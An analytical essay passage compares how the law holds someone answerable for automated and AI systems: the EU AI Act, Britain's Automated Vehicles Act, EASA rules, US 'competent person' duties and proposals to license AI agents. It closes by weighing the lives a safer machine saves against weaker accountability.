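This duty was due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it. According to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the rules for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts apply from 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a machine that directed air attacks. Civil aircraft mostly come under separate aviation law.

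The Act does not specify an exam, a minimum amount of practice or an expiry date, all of which NATO sets for its controllers. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the competent person is or how anyone will enforce the rule. The second complaint is overstated, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the fine falls on the organisation, and the overseer, who has a duty to the employer, holds no licence that could be revoked.

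Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a company take over the driver's duties. Each self-driving vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the authorities must be satisfied that the company is of good repute, has sound finances and can do the job. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but must take over when the vehicle issues a valid request. If nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

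The Act comes closer than most laws to serving each purpose of a driving licence. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and individual managers can also be prosecuted for it. Inspectors will investigate the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Under an earlier law, the vehicle's insurer pays victims first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so its effects are still unknown.

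In an opinion cited by Blanks and colleagues, EASA proposes European aviation rules that separate control of an aircraft from command of it, and states that "a human is always in command". Blanks and colleagues ask how much of the job a commander could still do without ever being able to control the aircraft directly. If the commander could do little of it, this approach risks creating the crumple zone that Elish describes.

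American workplace law gives safety duties to a "competent person" but keeps the employer liable. Federal construction rules define a competent person as someone who can identify hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. In a trench, for example, this person must inspect the walls every day and get the workers out at any sign of a collapse.

An article in the National Law Review advises manufacturers that AI does not replace competent or qualified persons, and that an employer cannot hand its legal duties to "a vendor or an algorithm". Cameras may detect a missing lock on a machine, but people must still carry out the periodic inspections. The safety regulator has not issued rules specifically on AI in safety programmes, so this advice is a legal interpretation of older rules written with people in mind.

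The article also recommends that people make the final decision to stop or restart work. Requiring a person's approval to stop seems too cautious. Light curtains already halt machines when a hand enters the danger zone, and workers would lose fingers if the machines had to wait for approval. It makes more sense to let the machine stop the work and require a person to restart it.

Of the four approaches, only Britain's allows the driver's role to be removed entirely, and it imposes the most demanding duties on the company. Part 108, the American proposal for delivery drones, would also rely on the company.

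### Licensing the machine

Some writers would license the AI system itself. In *Licensing AI Agents*, Misra (2024) proposes that AI systems in medicine, law and finance should pass tests set by professional boards, keep records of their decisions, and undergo regular audits and periodic re-certification. Misra, an executive at the healthcare company McKesson, gives the example of a medical system that must show it can diagnose diseases, recommend treatments and refer unclear cases to a doctor.

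Such a licence would improve on a one-off product approval in some ways. The board could limit the system to certain tasks, as NATO limits a controller whose laser practice has lapsed, and allow more tasks as evidence accumulated. Renewal would require someone to check whether the system still worked after its surroundings changed. A public register could show hospitals which version had passed and whether the board had suspended it elsewhere.

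Withdrawing an AI system's licence would not affect it as it affects a doctor, who loses an income and a reputation. The threat of suspension would not make the system more careful unless its makers trained it to respond that way, in which case the threat would have influenced the makers. The system also cannot give evidence to an inquiry in the way a doctor can. It could explain a decision, but investigators would have to check that the explanation matched what had led to it.

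Misra deals with this by keeping a licensed human "ultimately responsible" for the AI's decisions. In a hospital, a doctor would review the system's diagnoses and correct any mistakes. This limits substitution, because the hospital still needs the doctor's time. If the hospital saves money by giving each doctor too many diagnoses to review, the doctor becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for mistakes they had no time to catch. Htin describes some deep learning results as invisible to human vision. If so, even a doctor with enough time could not check them.

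The licence would also cover thousands of copies of the system at once. Simpson and Müller point out that authorities already license drugs this way, approving the compound rather than each tablet. A licence for an AI system would therefore be closer to a drug approval than to a doctor's registration. It would be more accurate to call it an approval with renewal dates, and a named person or company should be required to hold it. The holder would have something to lose, and a board could question them about why the system was in use.

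### A safer machine with thinner accountability

The strongest argument against requiring a human supervisor is that people may die for the sake of accountability. Suppose ten cleaners a year die across an industry with human supervisors, and six would die with machines. Requiring human supervisors would then mean four more deaths a year so that the families of the other six could question a licensed person. Most cleaners and most of their families would presumably choose the machine.

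The argument is even stronger where the alternative is no expert, as with Matthias's cancer software and, for many patients, the automated eye test for diabetes. Refusing these patients the machine because it cannot lose a licence would protect a form of accountability they do not currently have.

Fewer total deaths may not justify using a machine if it shifts risk to different people. Suppose the machine cut deaths among cleaners from ten to two, but its errors caused gas leaks that killed four people living nearby. Total deaths would fall from ten to six, but the neighbours could reasonably object that they were now in danger for the benefit of a plant they did not work in. Simpson and Müller regard fairness in redistributing risk as the crucial moral question for autonomous weapons, more important than finding someone to blame for each death. An army that used a machine to protect its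 own soldiers at the expense of civilians would fail that test even if fewer people died overall.

The argument also depends on the figure of six being correct and not changing. A software update could double it, and the industry might not notice for a year. Before the war in Iraq, exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of Patriot's identification system, and nobody fixed it. Someone whose job depends on noticing a rising death rate is more likely to look for one. Weak accountability can therefore make a machine less safe over time, even if it starts out safer than the person it replaced.

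An industry can usually have both the safer machine and a person who answers for it. The plant could use the machine and name a director who must publish its error rate, explain every death and shut the machine down if the rate exceeds the tolerated level. The director could fairly lose the post, or a licence to hold it, for ignoring a rising error rate or for letting a manager switch off the alarm to finish a shift on time. It would be unfair to punish the director for a single missed tank, since no director could have prevented it.
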